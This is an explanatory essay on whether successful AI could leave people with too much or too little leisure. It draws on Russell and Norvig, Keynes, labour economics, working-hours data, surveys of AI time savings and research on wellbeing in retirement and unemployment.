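# Too much or too little leisure as a risk of successful AI

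## The textbook warning, the forecasts behind it and the economics of free time

Machines that take over more of the world's work could leave people with more free time than they know how to use, or they could raise the pace and rewards of work until people have less free time than before. Computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig raise both possibilities in one line of the standard university textbook on artificial intelligence (AI): people "might have too much (or too little) leisure time".

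Leisure here means the time left after paid work, housework, care for others and necessities such as sleep. Someone with a short working week, or no job at all, may therefore have very little of it, for instance while looking after a sick parent. Too much or too little leisure could come about because AI works well, whereas most dangers that people associate with AI require a malfunction or a malicious user.

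### The line in the textbook

The warning appears in *Philosophical Foundations*, chapter 26 of the second edition (2003) of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Most of the chapter deals with whether machines can think. Section 26.3, "The Ethics and Risks of Developing Artificial Intelligence", deals with whether anyone should build them. If the effects of AI are more likely to be bad than good, Russell and Norvig argue, people in the field have a moral responsibility to redirect their research. They recall that the internal combustion engine brought air pollution as a side effect, and then list six problems that AI seems to pose:

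- People might lose their jobs to automation.
- They might have too much or too little leisure.
- They might lose their sense of being unique.
- They might lose some of their privacy rights.
- The use of AI might lead to a loss of accountability.
- The success of AI might bring about the end of the human race.

Russell and Norvig thus list leisure separately from unemployment, which makes sense because someone can keep a job and still gain or lose free time. They were fairly relaxed about jobs in 2003. Their example was consumer credit, where AI programs already handled card applications, charge approvals and fraud detection. In their view, the thousands of jobs these programs could be said to have replaced would not exist without the programs.

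The third edition keeps the leisure warning in section 26.3, on the ethics and risks of developing AI, rather than in section 27.4, "What If AI Does Succeed?", in the closing chapter. Koenig taught AI ethics from section 26.3 at the University of Southern California (*Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, 2019). In the preface to the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig mention a list of more than 1,000 schools that have used the book, so a great many computer science students have had access to the warning, though some may not have read as far as chapter 26.

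A similar concern appears in more recent safety research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence, has a category of "structural risks", harms that no person or AI system intends and that build up slowly enough for society to respond. Its examples include AI systems that undermine people's sense of achievement by doing more and more of their work, and AI entertainment and companions that distract people from more genuine pursuits. The paper leaves open whether such things count as severe harm.

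### Keynes and the permanent problem

The classic statement of the worry is much older than AI. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, written during a worldwide depression, the British economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) asked readers to look past the slump to economic life a hundred years ahead. He argued that from the earliest records to about 1700, the standard of life in the civilised centres of the earth had at most doubled, because important inventions were rare and capital failed to accumulate. Both obstacles had since gone. Capital that grows by 2 per cent a year multiplies about sevenfold in a century, and Keynes put the growth of technical efficiency at more than 1 per cent a year. He predicted that "progressive countries" would be four to eight times richer in a hundred years, provided there were no important wars and no important increase in population. This would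 take only modest growth, from 1.4 per cent a year for a fourfold increase to 2.1 per cent for an eightfold one.

Wealth alone does not produce leisure, so Keynes also needed a claim about what people want. He divided human needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, whose satisfaction makes a person feel superior to others. He thought a rich society could satisfy absolute needs, perhaps quite soon, after which people would prefer to put their energies into something other than economic life. He conceded that relative needs "may indeed be insatiable", since they rise with the general standard of living. If most spending in a rich country serves relative needs, people may never reach the point at which they would rather stop earning, however productive they become. Keynes expected absolute needs to matter more, but his essay gives no evidence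 for this.

Keynes expected trouble on the way from a "new disease", technological unemployment, which arises when machines save labour faster than people find new uses for it. He thought that within his own lifetime farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the human effort they then took. But he called the resulting unemployment "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". Workers in that phase have free time but no income. He also worried about their grandchildren, who would have plenty of income as well as free time if he was right.

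Keynes wrote that once people no longer had to struggle for subsistence, they would face their "permanent problem": how to use their freedom from economic cares and fill the leisure that science and compound interest had won for them. He believed evolution had shaped human beings for the economic struggle, and he thought of its end with "dread". His evidence was the people who had already escaped it. He thought many wives of the well-to-do in England and the United States suffered nervous breakdowns because wealth had taken away their traditional tasks. He saw the rich as humanity's "advance guard" in living with leisure, and judged that most of those with an independent income and no duties had "failed disastrously" at it. This is an impression of one class at one time, and Keynes marks it as his own opinion ("so it seems to me"). He also believed that people would do better with a little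 more experience.

The fifteen-hour week, the essay's most famous detail, is closer to a remedy for too much leisure than a forecast of how little work the economy would require, though readers often take it for a forecast. Keynes thought "the old Adam", an ingrained need to be busy, would remain so strong that everybody would want some work to be contented. He therefore proposed sharing the remaining work among as many people as possible. He thought three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week might postpone for a long time the problem of what to do with leisure.

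The essay also contains the other half of the textbook's warning, though as a minor point. Keynes expected some people to go on chasing wealth out of habit, always postponing enjoyment, but he thought everyone else would stop admiring them. He warned, however, that society would have to go on honouring avarice for at least another hundred years because it was useful.

### Several thousand television channels

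Forecasters of the 1960s and 1970s often returned to the subject, now with computers and automation in mind. Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer, predicted in 1964 that people would suffer from boredom in a society of enforced leisure. Arthur C. Clarke had imagined something similar earlier in his novel *Childhood's End*, in which benevolent aliens bring peace and prosperity to the earth. As MediaPost recounts, leisure and filmed entertainment grow enormously under alien rule, and one character, a stage director, complains that nobody has created anything new since the aliens came. People have nothing left to struggle for and too much to watch, with some five hundred hours of radio and television available every day.

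Clarke (1970) later made the point as a forecast in *The Future Isn't What It Used to Be*, which described life in 2001 for readers of a California Institute of Technology magazine. Robots would run the household, look after and teach the children, and fill in the tax return. Trained animals, perhaps an improved chimpanzee, would do other chores. Clarke wrote that manual labourers had already lost their function and that people with only clerical or executive skills would be next. He said politicians talked about full employment while the world was heading for "full unemployment". He then imagined readers objecting that all this would eliminate 99 per cent of human activity and leave people with "a future of boredom", in which the main problem was choosing among several thousand television channels.

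Clarke accepted the objection, but only for humanity "as it's constituted today". His remedy was lifelong education on a scale nobody had yet contemplated. Education would become the largest industry, ahead of entertainment, and society's main task would be to raise the school-leaving age to about 120. Clarke wanted education to change people, whereas Keynes hoped that small duties and short shifts would keep them content.

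Clarke's article is a much weaker argument about time than Keynes's. Clarke doesn't estimate how fast output would grow or explain how people without jobs would share in it. He predicts boredom from a list of inventions, several of which never arrived. He did add a large reservation, that ultra-intelligent machines would probably exist by 2001 and that once they did "all bets are off".

Some of the same inventions could also reduce leisure, although Clarke did not draw that conclusion. The satellites that were to carry thousands of channels would also let people use almost any skill from anywhere, so many could do most of their work at home. In a world of instant communication, a third of the people would be asleep at any moment, and nobody would know which third. Clarke treated this as a scheduling problem, and one solution he suggested was to find a chemical or electronic way to compress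 sleep into an hour or so a day. Work that can reach people anywhere and at any hour is a plausible cause of overwork, and people may not spend the hours saved from sleep resting.

Other writers of the period already doubted the age of leisure. Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock*, a bestseller about the speed of social change, came out in 1970. So did *The Harried Leisure Class*, in which the Swedish economist Staffan Linder argued that rising productivity makes time feel scarcer. Within AI research, Nils Nilsson was hopeful in a 1984 paper on AI, employment and income. He reasoned that most people would rather spend their time on something other than their present jobs, so they ought to welcome machines that reduce the need for toil.

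### Why higher productivity can shorten or lengthen the week

Linder and Nilsson could both start from rising productivity and reach opposite conclusions because higher hourly pay affects people in two ways. Richer people can afford more free time, so they tend to work less. Economists call this the income effect. But higher pay also means that an hour off costs more in lost earnings, which gives people a reason to work more. This is the substitution effect. Economists can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

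If output per hour rises eightfold, the top of Keynes's range, and hourly pay rises with it, a worker who stays at 45 hours a week will earn eight times as much as before. Cutting the week to 15 hours would still leave the worker with about 2.7 times the old income (8 × 15/45). Matching the old income would take a little over five and a half hours a week. Keynes expected people to end up near the 15-hour week.

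Some simple arithmetic connects the choices:

new hours ÷ old hours = growth in income ÷ growth in hourly pay

If hourly pay rises eightfold and people are content with 2.7 times the income, the working week shrinks to a third. It stays at 45 hours if they want eight times the income, and gets longer if the income they want grows faster than hourly pay. Keynes's distinction between absolute and relative needs concerns how much income people will want. Absolute needs level off, but relative needs rise with everybody else's income and so can keep the working week from shrinking.

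A small model shows how strongly the two effects can pull while nothing seems to move. Suppose the worker has 90 hours a week to divide between paid work and leisure, and judges each possible week by the formula

U = log C + log L

where U is satisfaction, C is income and L is hours of leisure. With pay of w per hour and h hours of work, C = wh and L = 90 − h. Satisfaction is greatest where an extra hour of work adds as much through income as it takes away through leisure, which happens when 1/h = 1/(90 − h). The answer is h = 45, and w has dropped out. Pay can rise eightfold and this worker will not change the working week by a minute.

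Now suppose that, after the rise, a tax collector takes a fixed sum from the worker, just large enough to leave the worker no more satisfied than before. This removes the income effect. Leisure still costs eight times as much per hour in lost pay, so the worker works about 74 hours instead of 45. If the collector then returns the money, the worker spends part of the gain on leisure and goes back to 45. The substitution effect added 29 hours and the income effect removed them. Slightly different tastes would shift the result towards Keynes's forecast of shorter weeks or towards longer ones, and only records of actual working hours can show which tastes people have.

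The example also assumes that pay keeps up with output. If the gains go instead to the people who own the machines, those owners can afford more leisure, but an hour off costs them no more in lost wages than it did before, so only the income effect applies. Workers whose hourly pay stays the same have no new reason to shorten their week. Those whose pay falls may need to work longer. A worker who loses a third of the hourly wage must work 67.5 hours to earn what 45 hours used to bring.

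### When being slightly better pays far more

The discussion so far has assumed that each extra hour of work earns the same as the one before it, but in some markets it can earn much more. Robert H. Frank and Philip J. Cook's *The Winner-Take-All Society* gave a name to economies in which a few people at the top receive far more than everyone else. In a winner-take-all market, being slightly better than one's rivals brings a far larger reward. Software is an obvious candidate because copying a finished program costs almost nothing, so the best product can serve nearly all the customers and the second best may find few.

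Suppose two programmers compete for a $2,000 contract. Each works 45 hours and has an even chance of winning, so each can expect $1,000, or about $22 an hour. If working five more hours would raise one programmer's chance to three in four, the expected reward would rise to $1,500, and each extra hour would bring in $100. But the other programmer can make the same calculation. When both work 50 hours, their chances are even again and each still expects $1,000. Both have lost five hours of leisure, and if only one of them went back to 45 hours, that programmer's chance of winning would fall to one in four.

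This differs from the substitution effect, where a worker on an ordinary wage who takes an evening off loses only that evening's pay. In a contest, an evening off may mean losing the whole prize, and the risk depends on how hard everyone else is working. A tool that makes both programmers twice as fast does not relieve the pressure, since each still needs to be ahead of the other. If the tool also lets the winner serve a larger market, the prize grows and the pressure gets worse.

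The people who build AI systems may be the clearest case. PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, a trade-press summary of a Wall Street Journal story, describes researchers at companies that compete for a small pool of talent with multimillion-dollar pay. Some have become multimillionaires, and several said they have no time to enjoy the money. One researcher, Madhavi Sewak, said that "there doesn't seem to be any kind of natural stopping point". On the income effect alone, people this rich should be among the first to take time off. The report shows that great wealth and very long hours can go together, but these researchers are a tiny and unusual group, and it cannot show how many other workers face rewards of this kind.

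Some people can therefore have too much leisure while others have too little, and this can be hidden in average working hours. If the average week falls from 45 hours to 15, everyone could be working 15 hours, or a third of the workforce could still be working 45 hours, in jobs where competition keeps hours long, while the other two-thirds have no paid work. Keynes wanted people to share the remaining work as widely as possible, but in a winner-take-all market someone who agrees to a fifteen-hour week is likely to lose to someone who works longer.

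## Working hours since 1930 and what AI has done to them so far

Keynes was about right on wealth but greatly underestimated working hours. Output per head in the United States is now roughly seven times its 1930 level, within the range of four to eight times that he predicted, but American workers still average more than twice the fifteen hours a week he expected.

### Hours per worker and hours per adult

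Angus Maddison, an economic historian, estimated that workers in 1929 averaged about 2,340 hours a year in the United States and 2,280 in Germany. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) puts the 2023 figures at about 1,800 and 1,340. The table averages these hours over 52 weeks, including holidays. It also gives a rough estimate per adult, calculated by multiplying the hours per worker by the share of people over about 15 who have a job.

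| Average paid hours a week | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Per worker, 1929 | 45 | 44 |
| Per worker, 2023 | 35 | 26 |
| Per adult, 1929 | about 25 | about 28 |
| Per adult, 2023 | about 21 | about 17 |

Countries measure hours differently, so the fall within each country is more reliable than the differences between countries. American hours per adult fell less than hours per worker because many more women took paid jobs.

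The German figure of 17 hours a week per adult is close to Keynes's 15, but few Germans work a 17-hour week. The average combines full-time employees with part-timers and with pensioners who do no paid work. Germany has therefore come near Keynes's figure without sharing the work out as he proposed.

Much of the decline in American working hours came early. Hours fell in the Depression, and a 1938 law required most employers to pay extra for work beyond 40 hours a week. Hours have fallen slowly since then, from an average of 38 a week in 1950 to 34 today, according to Schawbel's *AI will not give you Fridays off* (2026).

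People also start work later and retire earlier than they did in 1930, which weekly hours don't measure. Young people stay at school longer, and about a quarter of American men aged 65 and over are in the labour force now, compared with more than half in 1930. Jesse Ausubel and Arnulf Grübler estimated in *Working Less and Living Longer* (1995) that an average British worker's lifetime hours fell from 124,000 in 1856 to 69,000 in 1981. Because people also lived longer, work's share of the lifetime hours left after sleep and other bodily needs fell from about half to about a fifth. Much of the leisure that Keynes expected people to have during their working years has come in retirement instead.

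### Did leisure shrink or grow?

The economist Juliet Schor argued in *The Overworked American* (1991) that leisure was shrinking. Using a government household survey, she estimated that the average employed American worked 163 more hours in 1987 than in 1969, or about a month of full-time work. Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst reached the opposite conclusion in *Measuring Trends in Leisure* (2007). They compared time diaries, in which people record everything they did in a day, and found that between 1965 and 2003 men gained six to nine hours of leisure a week and women four to eight.

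The disagreement is partly about whom to count. Schor looked at people with jobs and found that women's hours rose about three times as much as men's. Aguiar and Hurst looked at all working-age adults, with or without jobs, and counted the drop in women's housework against the rise in their paid hours. The methods also differed. Schor relied on people's memories of their working hours, and John Robinson and Geoffrey Godbey, who had spent years on diary studies, found that people with long weeks tend to overstate them.

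Definitions of leisure also vary. Aguiar and Hurst's narrowest covers activities such as entertainment, socialising and hobbies. Their wider definitions add sleep, meals and personal care, and then childcare, which many parents would call work.

In *A Century of Work and Leisure* (2009), Valerie Ramey and Neville Francis found a much smaller gain in leisure, four or five hours a week per person since 1900. Men's paid hours had fallen, but women's had risen by about as much, young people were in school instead of at work, and men were doing more housework. So Schor may well have been right about many people with jobs, especially women who had moved into full-time work, while the average adult gained a modest amount of free time. Aguiar and Hurst also found that the least educated adults gained the most leisure, contrary to the expectation that free time goes to those who can best afford it.

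### Why the fifteen-hour week did not arrive

The simplest explanation for why working hours haven't fallen further since 1930 is that people wanted more things. American output per hour has risen about eightfold since then, so three hours of work a week per adult would now produce what the average adult produced in 1930. Hardly anyone wants to live at the 1930 level, without antibiotics or air conditioning. Some of the extra spending goes on what Keynes called relative needs, such as a house in a better district than other people can afford.

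But most employees can't freely choose their hours, although this explanation assumes they can. Training, recruitment and (in the United States) health insurance cost an employer roughly the same for each person however long that person works, so one employee on 40 hours is cheaper than two on 20. In 2018 Schawbel surveyed 3,000 employees in eight countries. When he asked how many days a week they would work if their pay stayed the same, 34% chose four, 28% chose five and 4% chose none. This is weaker evidence than it looks that employees want shorter hours but can't get them, because someone who would take Fridays off at full pay may not give up a fifth of their salary to do so.

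Germany and the United States had access to much the same machines, so the gap in their working hours suggests that policy can make a large difference. Edward Prescott attributed most of the gap to higher European taxes, which reduce the take-home pay from an extra hour of work. Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote thought unions and labour regulation mattered more. German law guarantees at least four weeks of paid holiday while American federal law guarantees none, a difference that no individual worker's taste for leisure can explain.

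Inequality also mattered, because when most income growth goes to people near the top, typical workers have less extra income to spend on time off. The highly paid could afford time off, but they often work in professions where promotion depends partly on hours worked.

### How much time AI saves and where it goes

Time saved by AI becomes leisure only if other work does not fill it. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of 5,512 Korean workers online in May and June 2025, asking how long they were at work, how much of that time they actually worked, and how AI had changed the time particular tasks took. Workers who had used generative AI in the previous week reported working 3.8% less on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Around half of them had saved almost nothing, while a small group had saved more than 20%.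 Across all workers, including those who had not used AI, the reduction was 1.4%.

Suh and Oh also asked how much people produced, taking output before AI as 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, so workers who saved more time did not tend to produce more. Suh and Oh conclude that workers take the gains mainly as on-the-job leisure, or time at work spent not working. Among users, the share of work time spent this way rose by 1.3 percentage points, about half an hour in a 40-hour week.

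That number looks too small to support the conclusion. If people stayed at work as long as before, a 3.8% fall in active work should have raised the share by about three percentage points. People must have used more than half of the time saved in some other way, perhaps by leaving earlier, unless their answers are inconsistent.

By contrast, 85% of the chatbot users in a Danish survey said they put the time saved into other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. The survey, reported in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), covered 25,000 workers in late 2024, in eleven occupations where chatbots ought to be especially useful, such as accounting, teaching and software development. Some of the tasks that filled the saved time exist only because of AI. Many teachers reported new work detecting homework that pupils had produced with a chatbot,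 and one in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot still had extra work because of chatbots.

Surveys like these are the only practical way to learn what people do with saved minutes, but respondents have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI, and they may not want to admit to idling. The wording of a question can also matter a lot. Royle's *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks* describes a survey of more than 1,000 knowledge workers for Zoom, which sells AI tools that promise to save time. In it, 76% of AI users said they saved at least half an hour a day. Royle presents this as workers taking their time back, but the 80% of users who said they would use the time for a proper break were stating an intention.

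AI saves some workers much more time than others. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026, including 20,275 workers. More than half of the workers did not use AI regularly, and a third said it saved them at least an hour a week. The 9% who said it saved them eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. In households earning $100,000 or more, 54% of workers reported saving at least an hour a week, compared with 19% in households earning under $50,000.

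If the workers who save the most time with AI kept that time as leisure, the extra leisure would go to well-paid people who often have little of it, but many may not get to keep it. In a survey by Lazer and colleagues, 66% of workers at workplaces where almost everyone used AI said their employer now expected more of them, compared with 25% where only a few people did. The survey used an online panel that was not a random sample, so the differences between groups are probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

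Official records don't depend on workers' memory. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to monthly Danish records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so a constant difference in hours between the groups would cancel out. By December 2024 they found no effect on hours, and could rule out an average change of more than 2%, or about 45 minutes in a 37-hour week. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2025), had put average time savings at 3%, so at most part of the time saved can have gone into a shorter recorded week. But payroll records don't show a longer lunch or an email answered at midnight, and either could have become more common.

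### Do AI users work longer days?

In November 2026 several news sites reported that people who use AI work up to 90 minutes longer a day. The claim comes from *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026), a release from ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees' computer activity. Tech Times' *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) reports that ActivTrak analysed 9,140 knowledge workers at 467 companies between April and September 2026. AI users had average workday spans of 8.4 to 9.1 hours, depending on how much they used it, against 7.6 hours for non-users, a difference of 48 to 90 minutes.

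A span can include lunch, errands and a trip to the gym, so it does not measure working time. This distinction got lost as the story spread. Wilkins (2026), in *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day*, called the figures active workdays and attributed the whole range to heavy users. Heavy users, who spend more than 45 minutes a day on AI over at least five sessions, did work 18 minutes more after hours than non-users, but the after-hours share of their day was almost identical, at 32.3% against 31.9%.

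ActivTrak had published nearly the opposite finding a few months earlier. *Moving Beyond the Hype* (Altemus, 2026) analysed 120,620 people on the company's software and reported that the deepest AI users had an average span of 6 hours 46 minutes, compared with 7 hours 5 minutes for more moderate users. Both figures are well below 8.4 hours, the shortest average for any group of AI users in the October release, even though the two periods overlap. Presumably the company sampled different people or measured the day differently. Monitoring software can record activity to the minute, but it misses work away from the computer, and the choice of sample and categories seems to matter more here than the precision.

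Even a reliably measured 90-minute gap would not show that AI lengthens the working day, because busy people may be more inclined to use AI. Suh and Oh found some evidence of this. Among otherwise similar Korean workers, each additional ten hours in the working week went with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of using AI, and people with strong work motivation were also more likely to use it. These differences are too small to produce the whole gap on their own.

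ActivTrak tracked 10,584 users, comparing the 180 days before they adopted AI with the 180 days after. Fortune (2026) reported that they saved no time in any kind of activity, and that their uninterrupted work sessions became 9% shorter. Following the same people over time rules out the explanation that AI users were always busier, but not the possibility that they turned to AI when their workload was rising.

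*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that offered Microsoft's Copilot assistant to randomly chosen employees. Those who used it spent less time on email. This counts against the idea that AI makes every activity take longer, though less time on email does not necessarily mean a shorter working day.

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for longer hours from the American time diaries of 124,385 people outside the technology sector, covering 2004 to 2023. The study used a language model to score each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing its tasks with AI patents. After ChatGPT appeared, the change in weekly working time was 3.75 hours greater for people in an occupation three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking than for people in one a quarter of the way up. The more exposed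 group also had less leisure, especially time spent relaxing, socialising and travelling. The study counted television, games, sport and hobbies as leisure, along with any sleep, meals and personal care beyond seven hours a day, but not housework or childcare.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that AI makes an hour of work more productive and lets employers measure effort more accurately, so they can tie rewards more closely to it. The increase in working hours was largest where workers had little bargaining power and firms faced strong competition, which fits the idea that, under competition, a useful tool can lead to longer hours for everyone.

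It is hard to believe that AI use alone caused an effect this large, which is more than a tenth of the average respondent's working week, when the diaries end only a year after ChatGPT's release. Exposure measures what AI might do in an occupation, whether or not anyone there uses it. Office jobs tend to have high exposure, and they were changing in 2023 for other reasons, including the return to the office after the pandemic. Humlum and Vestergaard knew which workers used chatbots and ruled out an effect a fifth as large, although strong Danish unions might explain some of the difference.

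Fieldwork by researchers from the University of California, Berkeley gives a better idea of how AI could lengthen the working day. They spent eight months at a technology company with 200 employees and published their findings in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026. *AI Users Are Working Up to 90 Minutes Longer Every Day* (Gil, 2026) reports that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked across more of the day, often without being asked. Xingqi Maggie Ye, one of the researchers, said the extra work often feels exciting at first, but then "what was once extra effort becomes standard performance". A study of one company without a comparison group cannot show how common this is, but the findings match what Lazer and colleagues heard about rising expectations.

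AI has probably packed more work into many working days without yet changing the average length of the paid week much. The evidence that it has lengthened the week is weaker than it appears from the headlines, and there is even less evidence that it has shortened the week.

### The two-day week and the limits of current evidence

Some business leaders expect a much bigger change. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has floated a two-day week, which at eight hours a day would nearly match Keynes's figure. Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, is more cautious and predicts a week of three and a half to four days within a few decades.

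Cutting a five-day week to four days reduces hours by 20%, and cutting it to two reduces them by 60%. Korean AI users saved 3.8% of their hours, less than a fifth of a working day each week. The 9% of American workers who say they save eight hours or more a week could already take Fridays off if they kept all the time they saved. Mark Dixon, the chief executive of the office provider IWG, doubts that employers will allow this. When asked about predictions of a shorter week, he replied, "Everyone is focused on productivity, so no time soon." Schawbel agrees, pointing out that personal computers and the internet let people take work home.

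These are good reasons to doubt that the week will shrink soon. They are much weaker reasons to doubt that it could shrink if AI took over most jobs entirely, because automating part of a job can affect hours in the opposite way to automating all of it. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work in a job and a person does the rest. Each hour of the person's time then supports

1 ÷ (1 − s)

times as much output as before. With half the work automated, an hour supports twice the output, and with 90% automated it supports ten times as much. As long as customers want the extra output and pay rises with it, the substitution effect gives people a growing reason to work long days. At 100% the formula breaks down, because there are no human hours left in the job to multiply.

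Nearly all the workers in these studies are on the rising part of that curve, most of them near the bottom. The Danish records and the American diaries end before 2025, so they mostly cover chatbots that helped with one task at a time. A programmer whose hour is worth ten times what it used to be has a strong reason to work longer hours, but if AI then takes over the last tenth of the job, the employer no longer has a reason to pay for those hours.

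## What studies show about free time and wellbeing

Retired and unemployed people both have plenty of free time, yet most retirees are satisfied with their lives, while unemployment usually makes people much less satisfied with theirs. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), by Chan, Bales and colleagues at the AI developer Google DeepMind, looks for the reasons in a survey of research on people who already live without a job or could afford to, including the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners and financially dependent spouses.

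Researchers think three factors explain much of the difference. The first is whether people chose to stop working. Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel forced out, for example by illness or a layoff, and they report worse physical and mental wellbeing than people who retired by choice, even after researchers adjust for health and income. The second is whether people can find the latent benefits of work elsewhere. These are what a job provides besides pay: a structured day, social contact, shared purpose, status and regular activity. The third is how strongly a society expects adults to work and how well it protects those who don't. In one comparison, plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets.

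The number of free hours is not one of the three factors, but it may still matter.

### How much free time is too much?

*Having Too Little or Too Much Time* (Sharif, Mogilner and Hershfield, 2021) is the most direct test of how free time relates to wellbeing. It defines discretionary time as time spent on activities whose main purpose is pleasure or something else worthwhile in itself, which excludes chores and dental appointments.

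The first sample was 13,639 working Americans surveyed between 1992 and 2008. They had an average of 1.8 hours of free time on a working day. Life satisfaction rose with free time up to about two hours a day and then levelled off. Only 3.5% of these workers had more than five free hours, so the sample could not show much about people with a lot of free time.

The second sample was larger and included people without jobs. In 2012 and 2013, 21,736 Americans gave a detailed account of the previous day and rated their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. Sharif and colleagues counted an activity as discretionary if at least 90% of people in an online poll did. Television, seeing friends and exercise qualified, and respondents averaged five and a half hours of discretionary time a day. This time, satisfaction fell at the high end. Ratings were 0.07 of a step higher for each extra hour up to about 3.4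 hours, and 0.04 of a step lower for each hour beyond that.

These differences are small. Someone with ten hours of free time a day would rate their life only about a quarter of a step below someone with 3.4 hours, and being married was associated with a difference twice as large. Free time explained 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings. Based on a graph, Sharif and colleagues suggest that less than two hours a day is too little and more than five is too much. But 48% of their respondents had more than five hours on the day they described, and it is hard to believe that nearly half of Americans have too much free time.

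One day is also a poor guide to how much free time a person usually has. Unhappiness may itself cause long empty days, since someone who is depressed may let obligations slide. Sharif and colleagues therefore ran two experiments that randomly assigned people to imagine different amounts of free time.

In one study, 2,565 people imagined having 15 minutes, three and a half hours or seven hours of discretionary time a day for at least six months, and predicted their wellbeing on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 5.52, 6.00 and 5.88. Compared with three and a half hours, the drop in predicted wellbeing was about four times as large at 15 minutes as at seven hours, where it was barely distinguishable from chance. People expected to feel stressed with 15 minutes and unproductive with seven hours.

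The other experiment, with 4,046 people, also varied how they imagined using the time:

| Predicted wellbeing (1 to 7) | 3.5 hours a day | 7 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time wasted | 5.30 | 4.90 |
| Time used productively | 6.08 | 6.20 |

Doubling the free time lowered wellbeing only when people imagined wasting it, and how they used the time mattered more than how much they had. However, the instructions told the people who imagined wasting it that their time would not feel useful, fulfilling or worthwhile, which nearly told them how to answer. Sharif and colleagues themselves call this "rather heavy-handed". People may also be wrong about how they would feel after six months.

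The diary results are consistent with this. Beyond about two and a half hours a day, more free time alone went with lower wellbeing ratings, but more free time with other people went with higher ratings at every amount. This evidence suggests that having several thousand television channels would have been a problem for Clarke's reader mainly if he watched them alone. Ratings also did not fall with more productive leisure. Respondents to an online poll chose which activities counted as productive, and their list includes running, hobbies, bowling and golf but not reading.

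### The unemployed of Marienthal

Marienthal, a village near Vienna, lost its textile factory in 1929, and almost every family lost work. Researchers began fieldwork there at the end of 1931. They collected records on 478 families and time sheets from 80 people, according to Migrant Knowledge (2020), a history website. *Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, reports that the villagers did very little with their unlimited free time.

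*Marienthal: The Sociography of an Unemployed Community* describes an Austrian village where most families lost their work when the factory closed. Library borrowing fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for loans. The park became overgrown, although nearly everyone had time to look after it. Men spent about a third of their mornings and two-fifths of their afternoons sitting at home, walking or standing around in the street. On many of the remaining half-days, they did little more than fetch water or go to the shop. In his time sheet, one man's only entry for ten to eleven was "in the meantime midday comes around", and he left the next hour blank.

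The researchers also timed people walking down the main street. Ten of the 17 women reached three miles an hour, but only seven of the 33 men did. Many of the women had lost factory jobs too, but they still had a household to run, so they gained much less leisure than the men.

In her theory of latent benefits, Marie Jahoda argued that people take a job for the money, but that it also gives them the structure, social contact, purpose, status and activity they need. She thought losing these was the main reason unemployment causes distress. Another psychologist, David Fryer, thought the main reason was the loss of income, because people without money can't plan or control their lives.

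Marienthal provides evidence for both. Household incomes there averaged a quarter of normal wages. Families that the researchers judged "unbroken" had about 34 schillings a month per adult or the equivalent in children, while families in despair or apathy had 19 to 25. Poverty explains why people stopped going to the theatre in Vienna. It is a less obvious reason to stop borrowing free library books, although hungry and worried people may not feel like reading.

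A later study of unemployed Australians compared the two theories directly. Chan and colleagues report that financial strain was the strongest predictor of low wellbeing. A lack of status, time structure and shared purpose also mattered, but a lack of social contact or regular activity did not.

Marienthal has other weaknesses as evidence about leisure. Nobody collected time sheets before the factory closed, so the clearest before-and-after comparisons come from records such as the library's. About sixty people had already emigrated, and Jahoda and colleagues thought these were the more energetic ones. The village doctor also reported that adults became healthier, especially in the early days of unemployment, because they were away from the factory's dust and heavy work and spent more time outdoors.

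Modern studies confirm that losing a job does harm. They separate cause from effect better than earlier ones by looking at plant closures, which put people out of work regardless of their health or motivation. In Denmark, which has a generous welfare state, people who lost their jobs in closures had a death rate 79% higher than expected in the first year and still 11% higher twenty years later. Some research finds that unemployed people's average mood during the day is about the same as that of people with jobs, since leisure is usually more pleasant than work. But their satisfaction with life as a whole is much lower. It seems that unemployed people can enjoy most of their day without being content with their lives.

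### Retirement

In a German study that Chan and colleagues describe, unemployed people's life satisfaction rose significantly when they reached retirement age and became retired instead of unemployed, even though their income and daily routine stayed essentially the same. A wider European study found a 23% fall in depression once people passed the early retirement age, without a significant rise in government payments or social activities.

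Unemployed people's wellbeing rises when they retire, which is the best evidence that free time alone does not make them unhappy. The most likely explanation is that nobody expects a retired person to have a job. Part of the gain could also come from no longer having to apply for work and face rejection.

Most people who retire from a job cope well too. More than 90% of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people through retirement, wellbeing changed little for about 70%, fell and then recovered for 25%, and rose steadily for 5%, often after they left a stressful job. It found no group whose wellbeing fell permanently, although it included only people who lived for about eight years after retiring. People over 66 in Sharif and colleagues' diary data averaged seven and a half hours of discretionary time a day, well above the supposed limit of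 five.

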